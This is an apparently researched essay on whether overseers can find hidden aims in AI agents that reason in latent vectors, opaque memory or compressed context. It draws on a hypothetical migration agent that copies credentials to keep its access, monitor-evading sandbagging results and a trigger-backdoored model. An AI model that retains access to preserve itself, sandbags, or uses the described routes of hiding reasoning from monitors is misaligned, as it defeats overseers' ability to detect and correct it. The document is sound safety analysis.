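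| Why the agent copied the credentials | After a replay | After rewording |
|---|---|---|
| It wrote down a reason to do so | The behavior remains | The behavior remains |
| Its training inclines it to keep access in situations like this | The behavior remains | The behavior remains if the new text describes the same situation |
| Its earlier text contained words with a private meaning for the model | The behavior remains | The behavior probably weakens |
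| It happened to draw an unlikely token at that moment | The behavior is rare | The behavior is rare |

Suppose the agent copies the credentials in 40 of 100 continuations of the original log, but in only 10 of 100 continuations of the reworded one. The difference of 30 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It would show that something in the original wording, beyond the meaning the rewriter understood, made the agent more likely to copy the credentials.

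It wouldn't show that this something was an aim. The rewriter may have dropped a detail, or the new text may read so unlike the agent's own style that the agent behaves differently in general. An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows how such a change can mislead. They trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one response, with written reasoning for each. When they deleted the reasoning about one question, accuracy on the other fell from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in place of the deleted reasoning restored the accuracy completely, so the model needed some text in that position, but its content made no difference.

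They saw a larger effect of the same kind in another model, Qwen3.5-397B. With lists of animals, fruits or colors as filler, its multiplication accuracy fell from about 90% to nearly zero because it stopped giving short answers and began producing long outputs. No hidden message was involved, so the company would need some comparisons before drawing conclusions from its own test. It could try several independent rewordings and also reword logs from agents that never copied anything. It could also check whether the agent still did its ordinary work as well as before. If the share of continuations in which it moved the servers correctly also dropped, say from 90% to 65%, the rewording had probably just made it a worse agent.

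If the agent behaves the same after the log is reworded, it may still have an unwritten aim. Its inclination to keep access may come from its training and return whenever it reads about a migration, however the log is worded. This is probably the most likely kind of unwritten aim in an ordinary transformer, and rewording can't remove it. The company might learn more by changing a fact in the log, for example by writing that the agent's access will be permanent. If the agent then stopped copying the credentials, the engineers would have reason to think it had been copying them to preserve access. If it kept copying them, they might suspect a habit of making backups.

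Paraphrasing also can't be relied on to remove every hidden message. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which paraphrasing was not enough to stop models from passing messages to one another through steganography, the hiding of information inside innocent-looking text.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about Astra in September 2026 concerned a model that writes ordinary tokens and whose reasoning its developer can read. The Information reported a looped design on September 1 and added that OpenAI was limiting looping to keep the chain of thought legible. Hashim recounts that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the report was true, this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines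 if the report was accurate.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm. His OpenAI colleagues Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll made similar statements, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. Pachocki also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how well their models can be monitored.

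Outsiders have been unable to check the figure because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the claim with invented numbers, 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. Pachocki also didn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole run, or whether the loops share a cache. A shared cache can make the hidden path grow with every token.

Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure and asked for more. He worried that OpenAI could later increase the number of loops, and he asked whether Astra's unwritten reasoning had improved faster than the existing trend and whether the new design would make it natural to add far more depth in the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki in an exchange that Kahn reports that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

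UK AISI's measurement partly answers the question about unwritten reasoning, since a rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is well above Redwood Research's trend. It doesn't show whether looping caused the rise. A rough estimate is that 1.3 times as many layers double the horizon, so a rise of that size would take about 2.3 times as many layers. Extra depth could therefore explain all, some or none of the rise, depending on how deep GPT-5.6 Sol was. Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers report depth, as a complement to measuring what models can do without writing.

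The looped design is less certain than much of the commentary implied. SBS noted after the release that OpenAI had not clearly said that Astra uses one. Understanding AI later stated it as fact without citing confirmation from the company. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that Astra loops three or four times, but this is the writer's guess, based on Pachocki's statement.

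### What OpenAI found

The evidence for the decline in monitorability is stronger, because OpenAI measured it and reported it against its own interest. In its tests, one model performs a task and another tries to work out from the chain of thought what the first one did, for example whether a hint influenced its answer. The monitoring model succeeded less often with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When it wrote at length, the difference mostly disappeared, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, on health questions, a hint shifted Astra's answers while its written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the hint.

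If the migration agent writes only a few words between its tool calls, a reader has little evidence of its aims, even if the agent has done nothing a person would call planning, let alone concealed a long plot in its vectors. Rewording the log would also help less, because it would contain hardly any prose to reword. UK AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more unclear phrases. Someone rewording such a phrase would have to guess its meaning, so any change in the agent's behavior could reflect a wrong guess.

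OpenAI also tested how well Astra can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. It calls this ability controllability and would prefer it to be low, because a model that can control its reasoning could also control what a monitor sees. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

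OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes did not cause this increase in controllability, but that claim does not extend to monitorability in general. OpenAI doesn't rule out that the architecture improved Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, which would reduce its need to write. OpenAI also found that controllability rose together with that ability, and is still investigating why.

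In the most reassuring test, which used harder tasks, OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems to solve secretly while it worked on software. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It solved some of them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that it can do without a chain of thought. The number of such tasks will grow as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

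Monitors already miss some aims. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also has access to the answers, caught almost none for either model. A wrong answer looks the same whether a model gave it on purpose or by mistake. Copying credentials during a migration could be ambiguous in the same way, since an administrator might do it for a legitimate backup.

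### Statements since September

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, including Korbak and Balesni, who had publicly supported Pachocki's statement about depth a month earlier. In an open letter reported by Understanding AI, the three wrote that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. They argued that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further. The researchers believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing this issue. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

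The letter is consistent with what Korbak and Balesni said in September, because a model can stay within twice the depth of GPT-4 and still write down less of its reasoning than any earlier model.

OpenAI wrote in the Astra system card that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gave no figure for the limit. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. According to the post, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but thezvi expects monitoring of the reasoning alone to lose most of its value soon, if it hasn't already.

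## Can an overseer find an aim in continuous thoughts?

If the migration agent worked out its plans in continuous thoughts, its overseer would have no reasoning text to read. The overseer could still save the vectors during the run, or rebuild them by replaying it, and compare them with the commands the agent wrote. In the clearest success so far, the model was very small and the researcher had planted the aim. Finding an aim that nobody knows about is much harder, and in some models continuous thoughts may contribute too little to the model's computation to contain one.

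### Two ways to read a vector

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's vectors, using runs labeled as having or lacking a certain property. It usually computes p = σ(w·z + b), where z is the vector, w and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If z is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. Because the examples need labels, a probe can only detect a property its trainer has already thought of. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies the property, such as an unusual word in the prompt. And it can detect information that is present in the vector but that the model never uses.

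A vocabulary readout, or logit lens, treats a vector as if it were the output of the model's top layer and lists the tokens the model would most likely write from it, without needing any labels. If one of the migration agent's thoughts gave "credentials", "copy" and "backup", the overseer would know roughly what the thought was about, but not whether the agent meant to keep the credentials. The readout fails when a vector stores information in a form that doesn't correspond to words. Kshirsagar tried it on a chess model's written reasoning, and at layer 28 it almost never showed which piece the model was about to name. A refined version, the Jacobian lens, first converts the vector into the form the top layer uses, and it showed the piece about 94% of the time. An overseer using only the plain readout would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't yet chosen a piece.

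### An aim behind two triggers

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut-style model to reason immorally while acting morally. The model was GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. The training data was 10,000 short social scenarios, each with a norm, a moral action and an immoral one. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote two five-step chains of reasoning. One weighs the norm and chooses the moral action. The other considers deception and harmful options, and may end in either action.

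Ramjee added two symbols to the model's vocabulary as triggers. The model learned to reason immorally but act morally when the prompt contained only the arming trigger, and to reason and act immorally when it contained both triggers. The release trigger alone made no difference. Training then replaced the written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts, as in Coconut. Ramjee calls a chain of thoughts "armed" if adding the release trigger would make the model act immorally, so nobody has to interpret the vectors to label a chain.

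On 1,000 new scenarios, with six thoughts before each answer, the model acted morally in 94.2% of cases without triggers, 93.8% with only the release trigger and 91.7% with only the arming trigger. With both triggers, it acted morally in 12.4%. Someone who saw only the armed model's actions before the release trigger would have had little reason to suspect it.

For each of the six thoughts, Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger. The main test was whether the same probe could distinguish armed runs from runs without any trigger, since both usually end in a moral action. Guessing would be right half the time.

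| Thought | Accuracy on the training comparison | Accuracy on armed runs against runs without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

The probe therefore held up on new scenarios, but only for the early thoughts. Ramjee writes that accuracy on the new comparison was above 88% for every thought, but that is true only of the training comparison. Ramjee's explanation is that the model plans and then suppresses the plan, with armed chains starting close to those that end in immoral actions and finishing close to ordinary ones. If so, an overseer who checked only the last thought would miss most of the evidence.

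A simpler explanation, however, is that the probe scores well by detecting traces of the arming trigger, which is in the prompt for only one group of runs in both comparisons. Those traces could fade over six thoughts whether or not the model was suppressing anything. Ramjee chose the comparisons so that the probe couldn't rely on the release trigger, but it could still rely on the arming trigger. The result would be more convincing if the same probe worked on a model that had learned the immoral reasoning from some other cue.

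The experiment also doesn't show that the thoughts cause the immoral actions. Ramjee argues that they do, because the release trigger has no effect unless the model is armed. But the model can attend to both triggers in the prompt when it writes its answer, so it may have learned to act immorally whenever it sees the two together, regardless of its thoughts. Replacing its thoughts with those from an ordinary run, while leaving both triggers in place, would help to settle this.

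Even taken at face value, an accuracy of 89.4% would be too low for routine monitoring. Suppose that one chain in 1,000 is armed and that the probe is equally accurate on armed and harmless chains. Out of 100,000 chains, it would flag about 89 of the 100 armed ones and about 10,600 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. The overseer could require a higher score before raising an alarm, but would then miss more of the armed chains.

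### Do the thoughts affect the answer?

A continuous thought that doesn't affect what a model does can't hold an aim that guides the model. Kshirsagar's chess model has four such thoughts before it writes a move. After reinforcement learning had raised the model's share of legal moves, Kshirsagar tested several replacements for the thoughts on 1,000 positions. The model played about as well with random noise in their place, which shows that continuous thoughts may have no effect on what a model does.

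| What filled the four positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 56.7% |
| One fixed vector, averaged from thoughts about 30 other boards | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 55.5% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 54.7% |
| A padding symbol | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 11.3% |

The first three results are statistically indistinguishable, and removing the thoughts lowered the result by only two percentage points. The larger drops with padding and zeros probably occurred because the model had never processed such inputs in training, not because it had lost information it needed.

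The thoughts also barely changed from board to board. Their average cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When Kshirsagar applied the Jacobian lens to them, the output was mostly incoherent. Since the lens had worked on the same model's written reasoning, this suggests that the thoughts contained little about the particular game.

But the model was also bad at chess. It chose the same move as a strong chess program in only about 10% of positions, which Kshirsagar estimates is no better than picking legal moves at random. Thoughts may have little to contribute in a model that isn't working out good moves. Kshirsagar discusses a contrary result from Switch, an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems partly in hidden vectors. On problems it had solved with the help of those vectors, random replacements lowered its accuracy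 by 9.5 percentage points, and skipping the hidden steps lowered it by 19.

Chang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could turn continuous thoughts into vectors resembling those of the corresponding written steps. They could also change up to 24.1% of a model's answers by slightly adjusting an early thought. Yet when they transplanted all the thoughts from one problem into another, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. They think the transplants transferred a plan, because the answers tended to shift towards those of the other problem. The low rate of changed answers suggests to me that the thoughts play a smaller role than that.

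An overseer could try the same kind of replacement before trying to read the thoughts. If the migration agent copies the credentials just as often with noise in place of its thoughts, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in its weights or in the cached text. But the test has to include the rare steps where the agent could obtain credentials. It might use its thoughts to plan about them only then, and an average over thousands of ordinary steps would hide this.

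### Latent and written reasoning compared

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors. The researchers ran each question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer might be 1020. A model relied on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. The researchers could identify these cases by comparing the two runs, but they gave the monitor only the run with the hint. Like a hidden aim, reliance on a hint can change what a model does without appearing in its reasoning.

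The researchers used versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in continuous vectors using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. Some hardly used the hints at first, so the researchers trained all the versions further until they did.

In school mathematics, the written reasoning often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. Its answer contradicted the last step of its working in 79% of cases when it relied on the hint, and in 4% when it did not. Common-sense questions allow many plausible arguments for an answer, so the reasoning and the answer were mismatched in only 26% of cases when the model relied on the hint, and in 7% when it did not. On these questions, reading the reasoning gave a monitor no clear advantage.

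A probe on the vectors at the answer was the most consistently successful monitor, however the model had reasoned. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in words.

The vocabulary readout worked well on mathematics, where it often showed numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on this noisy text did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the readout gave mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT includes a decoder trained to turn each thought back into the written step it replaced, but on these questions the decoder translated every thought into a vague phrase beginning with "People". The decoder didn't improve monitoring on either task.

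The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar material. Each score below is the chance that a probe gives a higher rating to a run that relied on the hint than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Brackets show the change from familiar questions.

| How the model reasons | New mathematics questions | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
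| In words | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| In vectors, CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| In vectors, SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

On the new common-sense questions, the probes lost three to five times as much accuracy with the latent models as with the model that wrote its reasoning. The probe's accuracy on CODI was still close to its accuracy on written reasoning, but on SIM-CoT it was barely better than guessing. Over two days, an agent is likely to meet situations the probe wasn't trained on, so these drops matter more to its overseer than the scores on familiar questions.

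The main probe also read the vectors at the answer, not those at the thoughts. A similar probe on the migration agent might not raise an alarm until the agent was already writing the command that copies the credentials. Probes restricted to the thoughts also detected some signal, but it was weaker on common-sense questions, perhaps because the thoughts contribute little to those answers. Ferreira and colleagues cite work including Dilgren and Wiegreffe's *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) for the finding that removing latent states doesn't lower accuracy on such questions. On mathematics, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could partly recover the intermediate calculations in Coconut and CODI.

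### Vectors that stay close to words

Some designs keep their vectors much closer to language. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing from left to right. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma passes on a draft of the text and one vector for each position. Each vector is a mixture of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, much like a soft token.

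If nobody can read these vectors, DiffusionGemma's longest hidden path runs through all 48 rounds. Its opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes one token at a time. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would cut its depth to about a third. If people can read the vectors, the hidden path ends after each round and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

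To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from the vectors. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the discarded information for those tests.

Engels and colleagues then looked at which tokens remained while the model answered 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these tokens either eventually appeared at or near the same position or were similar in meaning to one that did. Keeping the eight most probable tokens at each position also preserved the model's performance, but many of those tokens made no sense in context. They were probably noise, though the researchers can't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

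A draft can contain something important that the final text leaves out. In one experiment, the model had to continue a series of numbers in which each term depended on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A migration agent built this way could perhaps draft a command to copy the credentials, arrange its other commands around it, and replace it before the block was final. An overseer could then find the command only in saved drafts.

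Monitors that read the finished text did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4 on a standard set of tests. But the responses in these tests spanned many blocks, and DiffusionGemma passes only text from one block to the next. The tests are therefore weak evidence about what the model could hide within a single block.

Engels and colleagues concede that their argument for readability is "not airtight", and that calling a vector readable could lead people to mistake deceptive reasoning for harmless reasoning. One gap is that the reduced vectors still contain exact proportions. A mixture could be 60% "remove" and 40% "keep", or 55% and 45%, and a list of the two words wouldn't show what the model does with the difference.

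They also attribute much of the readability to this particular design, which pulls every vector towards the embeddings of real tokens. Coconut doesn't pull its thoughts towards words like this. DiffusionGemma works just as well with the reduced vectors, so a company could use them permanently. That would leave much less room for an unwritten aim, even if an overseer misread some of the vectors.

### Can these methods replace readable text?

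Redwood Research (2026) warned in September that designs that use opaque recurrence or have agents communicate in vectors could quickly make monitoring much harder. One could reply that a model's activations often reveal more than its text. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, the probe at the answer usually matched or beat monitors that read the text, even for models that wrote out their reasoning.

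Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's vectors in words, provide further support. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, audits with this method showed that models often think far more than they express in their written reasoning. In an example from *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the research, the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of conversations with real users. Claude mentioned this far less often.

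These results are a good reason to inspect activations as well as text. They don't show that an overseer could do without the text, because Claude writes its reasoning in words and its overseers have both. Text also helps people learn what to look for. An investigator who reads that an agent wants to keep its access learns of an aim nobody had suspected, and can use the passage to label examples for a probe. With continuous thoughts, the company would probably have to train the aim into some agents deliberately and hope that it looked the same in the vectors as an aim that arose by itself.

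Natural language autoencoders come closest to solving this problem, since they need no labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes an audit in which AI agents that used them investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. But the researchers could check the agents' findings because they had misaligned the model themselves. Nobody could check a description of an unknown aim that way. A description good enough to rebuild the vector may also mislead a human reader. Engels and colleagues list applying the method to DiffusionGemma's intermediate vectors as an open problem.

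Models can also learn to evade probes. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which models changed their activations so that a monitor could no longer detect what they were doing, and they do not settle whether their own results would hold under reinforcement learning. If the company penalised its agents whenever a probe detected an intention to keep access, the alarms might stop either because the agents had dropped the aim or because they now represented it differently. With written reasoning, the company could at least also look for the aim in the text.

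## What changes when hidden state outlives the run that produced it?

When the migration ends, the company starts a new agent to look after the servers, using the same model in a new session with an empty cache. The first agent carried the ban on touching the billing database and perhaps an unwritten aim to keep administrator access. Either one can reach the new agent only through what the company hands over or the weights both agents share.

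### Three ways to hand over

The company could give the successor the full transcript. The successor would then compute the same keys and values as its predecessor, apart from rounding differences. It would receive the prohibition word for word, but its cache would also contain anything unwritten that the text had produced in the old cache. The overseer could read as much as before.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex already works this way within a conversation. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex sends the whole history again with each request, and the server reuses its earlier computation if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Some hidden state therefore outlives the request that produced it, but the server can use it only where the same text is present. The drawback is that the history can get too long. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds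 of tool calls in one turn and fill its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

A written summary is shorter, and the prohibition survives if the summary mentions it. The old cache is gone, so the unwritten aim survives only if it influenced the summary or if the model's weights produce it again. A sentence influenced by the aim, such as "Administrator access is still needed for follow-up checks," could read like an ordinary fact about the job, though an overseer could at least see it and question it.

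Having another model reword the summary would remove some private meanings, but not that sentence. Similarly, Sheffield and colleagues argue that occasional rewording destroys hidden intermediate steps but keeps any conclusion the model has put into plain words. They also warn that frequent rewording takes a lot of computation, partly because the model loses its cache each time. At a handover, the successor has no cache to lose, so rewording the summary then would add little computation.

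The third possibility is a file of memory vectors. A file of 64 vectors, each containing 8,192 numbers, would take up about a megabyte. Sheffield and colleagues describe such opaque memories as something future models might use, whereas some of today's models keep memories as text. The overseer could ask the successor which rules it was following, but its answer might leave out part of what the vectors contain.

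| Handover | The prohibition on billing | The unstated aim to keep access | What the overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Arrives word for word | Returns if the old text produces it | Everything the first agent read or wrote |
| Written summary | Arrives if the summary includes it | Returns if it shaped the summary or comes from the weights | Everything in the summary |
| Stored vectors | May arrive, weakened or intact | May arrive without ever having been in words | Only what probes or similar tools can detect |

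### Two hundred sessions and one missing log

Suppose the company uses the vector memory for 200 sessions. Each session reads the memory, does a day's work and replaces the memory with a new version. If mₙ is the memory after session n and xₙ is that session's log, then

mₙ = Fₙ(mₙ₋₁, xₙ)

Fₙ stands for the model version and settings in session n. Rebuilding m₂₀₀ requires m₁₉₉, which requires m₁₉₈, and so on back to the initial empty memory. A stored vector's lineage is all the logs, inputs and model versions that went into it.

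Now suppose that a retention rule makes the company delete the log of session 40, perhaps because it contained customers' personal data. The company still has 199 of its 200 logs. It can rebuild m₁ to m₃₉, and it has m₂₀₀ because the agent is still using it. But it can't rebuild m₄₀, and without m₄₀ it can't rebuild m₄₁ to m₁₉₉, so deleting one log makes 160 memories unrecoverable.

The company can still read the logs of sessions 41 to 200, so it knows what the agent wrote and did. But it can't replay those sessions exactly, because each began by reading a memory that no longer exists.

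Written notes avoid this problem because the successor in session 41 reads the notes from session 40 as part of its prompt, so they appear in the log of session 41. A saved copy of the vectors provides the same kind of record from the point where someone saved it.

| Memory and records | Memories the company has or can rebuild | Memories it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors, with every log except session 40's | 1 to 39, and 200 | 40 to 199 |
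| The same, with a saved copy from session 50 | 1 to 39, and 50 to 200 | 40 to 49 |
| Written notes, with every log except session 40's | 1 to 200 | None |

The lost memories would have helped the engineers find out where an aim came from. Suppose the agent in session 201 copies some credentials, and the engineers suspect its memory. With all 200 versions, they could load m₁₀₀ into a test agent and see whether it also copies credentials. If it does, they try m₅₀, and if not, m₁₅₀. Each test halves the range, so eight rounds would find the session in which the behavior began, provided it continued from then on. With the log of session 40 missing, they might learn only that m₃₉ doesn't cause the behavior and m₂₀₀ does, which leaves 161 sessions in which it could have started.

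The damage the missing log does to a replay also depends on how quickly the memory fades. Suppose the memory works like the one-number recurrent state and keeps a fraction A of its old contents in each session. By session 200, what session 40 added has shrunk by a factor of A¹⁶⁰. If A is 0.9, almost nothing is left, so the engineers could restart from m₃₉ at session 41 and get very close to the real m₂₀₀. If A is 0.99, a fifth of the contribution remains, and if A is 0.999, about 85% does.

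A memory that preserves an aim for months must fade slowly, at least in the part that holds the aim, so approximate replay is least reliable for the contents that matter most here. Deleting a session's log doesn't delete what the session added to the memory. In the slowly fading example, most of that addition still influences the agent 160 sessions later, even though the text that explains it is gone.

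### Memory that a model learns as it reads

Some research models store what they read by training a part of themselves while they are running. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe a family of methods in which a layer contains a small network that learns to predict each token's value from its key. An ordinary cache would store the key and the value separately. Here, the layer adjusts the network's weights W after each token to reduce the error

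‖g(k; W) − v‖²

where g(k; W) is the network's prediction from the key k, and v is the actual value.

For example, if the network is a single weight w that starts at 1, and the token has a key of 2 and a value of 6, the network predicts 2 × 1 = 2 instead of 6. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. The weight now roughly encodes the pair, and later pairs will change it again. If the network is one grid of weights, this method is the same as DeltaNet, a close relative of the recurrent layers in Kimi-K3. So a recurrent state can already be a small memory that the model trains as it reads.

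Tandon and colleagues go further and update part of the main network. Their model reads about 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted each of them, and adjusts its weights before it reads the next batch:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over batch i)

The gradient is the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain anything older only in its weights. The model updates the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each has a second, frozen layer beside it to protect what the model learned in its original training. When the model writes, it also trains on its own tokens as soon as they fill a batch.

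In a small preliminary experiment, starting weights from an ordinary training method gained very little from such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during training and choose starting weights that predict well after them. On texts of 128,000 tokens, their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted slightly better on average than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast.

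It was much worse than full attention at exact recall. In a test that required finding a pass key hidden in a long text, it always succeeded at 8,000 tokens, which fits inside the attention window. At 128,000 tokens it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

A migration agent of this kind might lose the exact wording of the billing prohibition and keep only a general impression of how the job was going. A habit of holding on to access could perhaps outlast the rule meant to limit it. However, the test used arbitrary strings, and a model may retain an instruction better if that instruction keeps affecting the text that follows.

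State held in updated weights can be rebuilt from the log if the investigator has the starting weights, the batch boundaries and the other training settings. Tandon and colleagues reset the updated weights between documents, so an investigator would not need to trace the state back through earlier documents. If a company kept the weights from one session to the next, it would have the 200-session problem with a much larger memory. Even in a model with 760 million parameters, the updated part contains 88 million numbers.

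Whether this amounts to hidden reasoning is debatable. Sheffield and colleagues count weight updates during a run as part of its opaque serial depth, because an update can carry information from the last layer back to earlier ones. They worry more about the kind of update Tandon and colleagues use, in which the original training directly rewards the model for storing useful information in its weights, than about plain updates. They think even these are much less dangerous than continuous thoughts, unless the updates are very frequent.

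They don't count ordinary training between runs, even if it happens while the model is in use. That is reasonable for a measure of reasoning depth, but it misses one way aims can carry over from run to run. A company that regularly trained its agents on their own sessions could pass on an inclination to keep access without any memory file.

### Agents that send each other vectors

A successor can also work alongside the first agent, exchanging vectors with it instead of messages. In the research method Cache2Cache, one language model passes its KV cache to another, which combines it with its own. The method's developers report that the pair was about 3 to 5% more accurate and about twice as fast, compared with communicating in text.

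Passing a complete, unaltered cache to another copy of the same model would be equivalent to passing on the transcript. An overseer could read the text that produced the cache, and an investigator could recompute the cache from that text. A cache that another network has converted or compressed has no text equivalent, so an investigator would need the sender's log, the converter's weights and the order of the exchanges to rebuild the receiver's state. If ten agents read and write a shared memory, one agent's missing log can prevent investigators from replaying the other nine.

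Because depth alone doesn't capture this risk, Sheffield and colleagues also propose measuring the largest amount of computation in any group of models that interact without using readable text. If 100 agents exchange written messages, each agent counts as its own group, but if they exchange vectors, all 100 form one group, even though the longest chain of reasoning may be no longer. An aim could spread through such a group without appearing in any written message.

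Sheffield and colleagues expect that building models with deep recurrence could take a lot of research and engineering, but that connecting them to each other might then be very easy. They would prefer developers to avoid opaque communication between agents even if deep recurrence is unavoidable.

### Compressed context that customers can't read

Codex used to compact a long conversation by asking the model for a summary, which replaced the history. According to Bolin, it now calls a service that compacts conversations more efficiently and returns an encrypted item, which preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. OpenAI says in its documentation that the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

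The documentation doesn't specify whether the encrypted content is text or vectors, though this sounds like a description of memory vectors. The difference matters because anyone at OpenAI with the key could read text, but decrypting vectors would yield only numbers.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that the result of compaction is text. OpenAI calls it a summary that the model produces, and the documentation for ExOpenAI, an independent software library, calls it the "compaction summary". In an example from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers, compaction uses 310 output tokens, as it would if the model were writing a short text.

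A complaint on OpenAI's developer forum fits less well. In *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error*, LoGic142 reports that the service returned an item and then rejected it for being 17.6 million characters long, when the limit is about 10.5 million. If the characters use the common base64 encoding, the item holds about 13 megabytes, far more than a normal summary. About 800 vectors of 8,192 numbers would fit in that space, but images or a software fault could also explain the size.

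If the migration agent used this service, the company's own record would have a gap. OpenAI tells customers that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small. A company that also deleted that earlier material from its archive would be left with an item it can't read. Later items build on earlier ones. According to Vercel, each new item "stacks on top of the previous one". Some of the history stays readable, though. *Compact context*, a page from another such service, Bifrost, says that the output contains the user's original messages followed by the encrypted item. If the company gave the prohibition in one of those messages, it would remain word for word, while the agent's reasoning about its access would go into the encrypted item.

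When a developer gives an agent a new tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction also saves the tool's description in the encrypted item, and the agent can keep using the tool through repeated compactions. Someone reading only the remaining text might not realise that the agent still had it. For tools hosted on certain outside servers, the item saves only the server's label, and the customer has to supply the address and credentials again.

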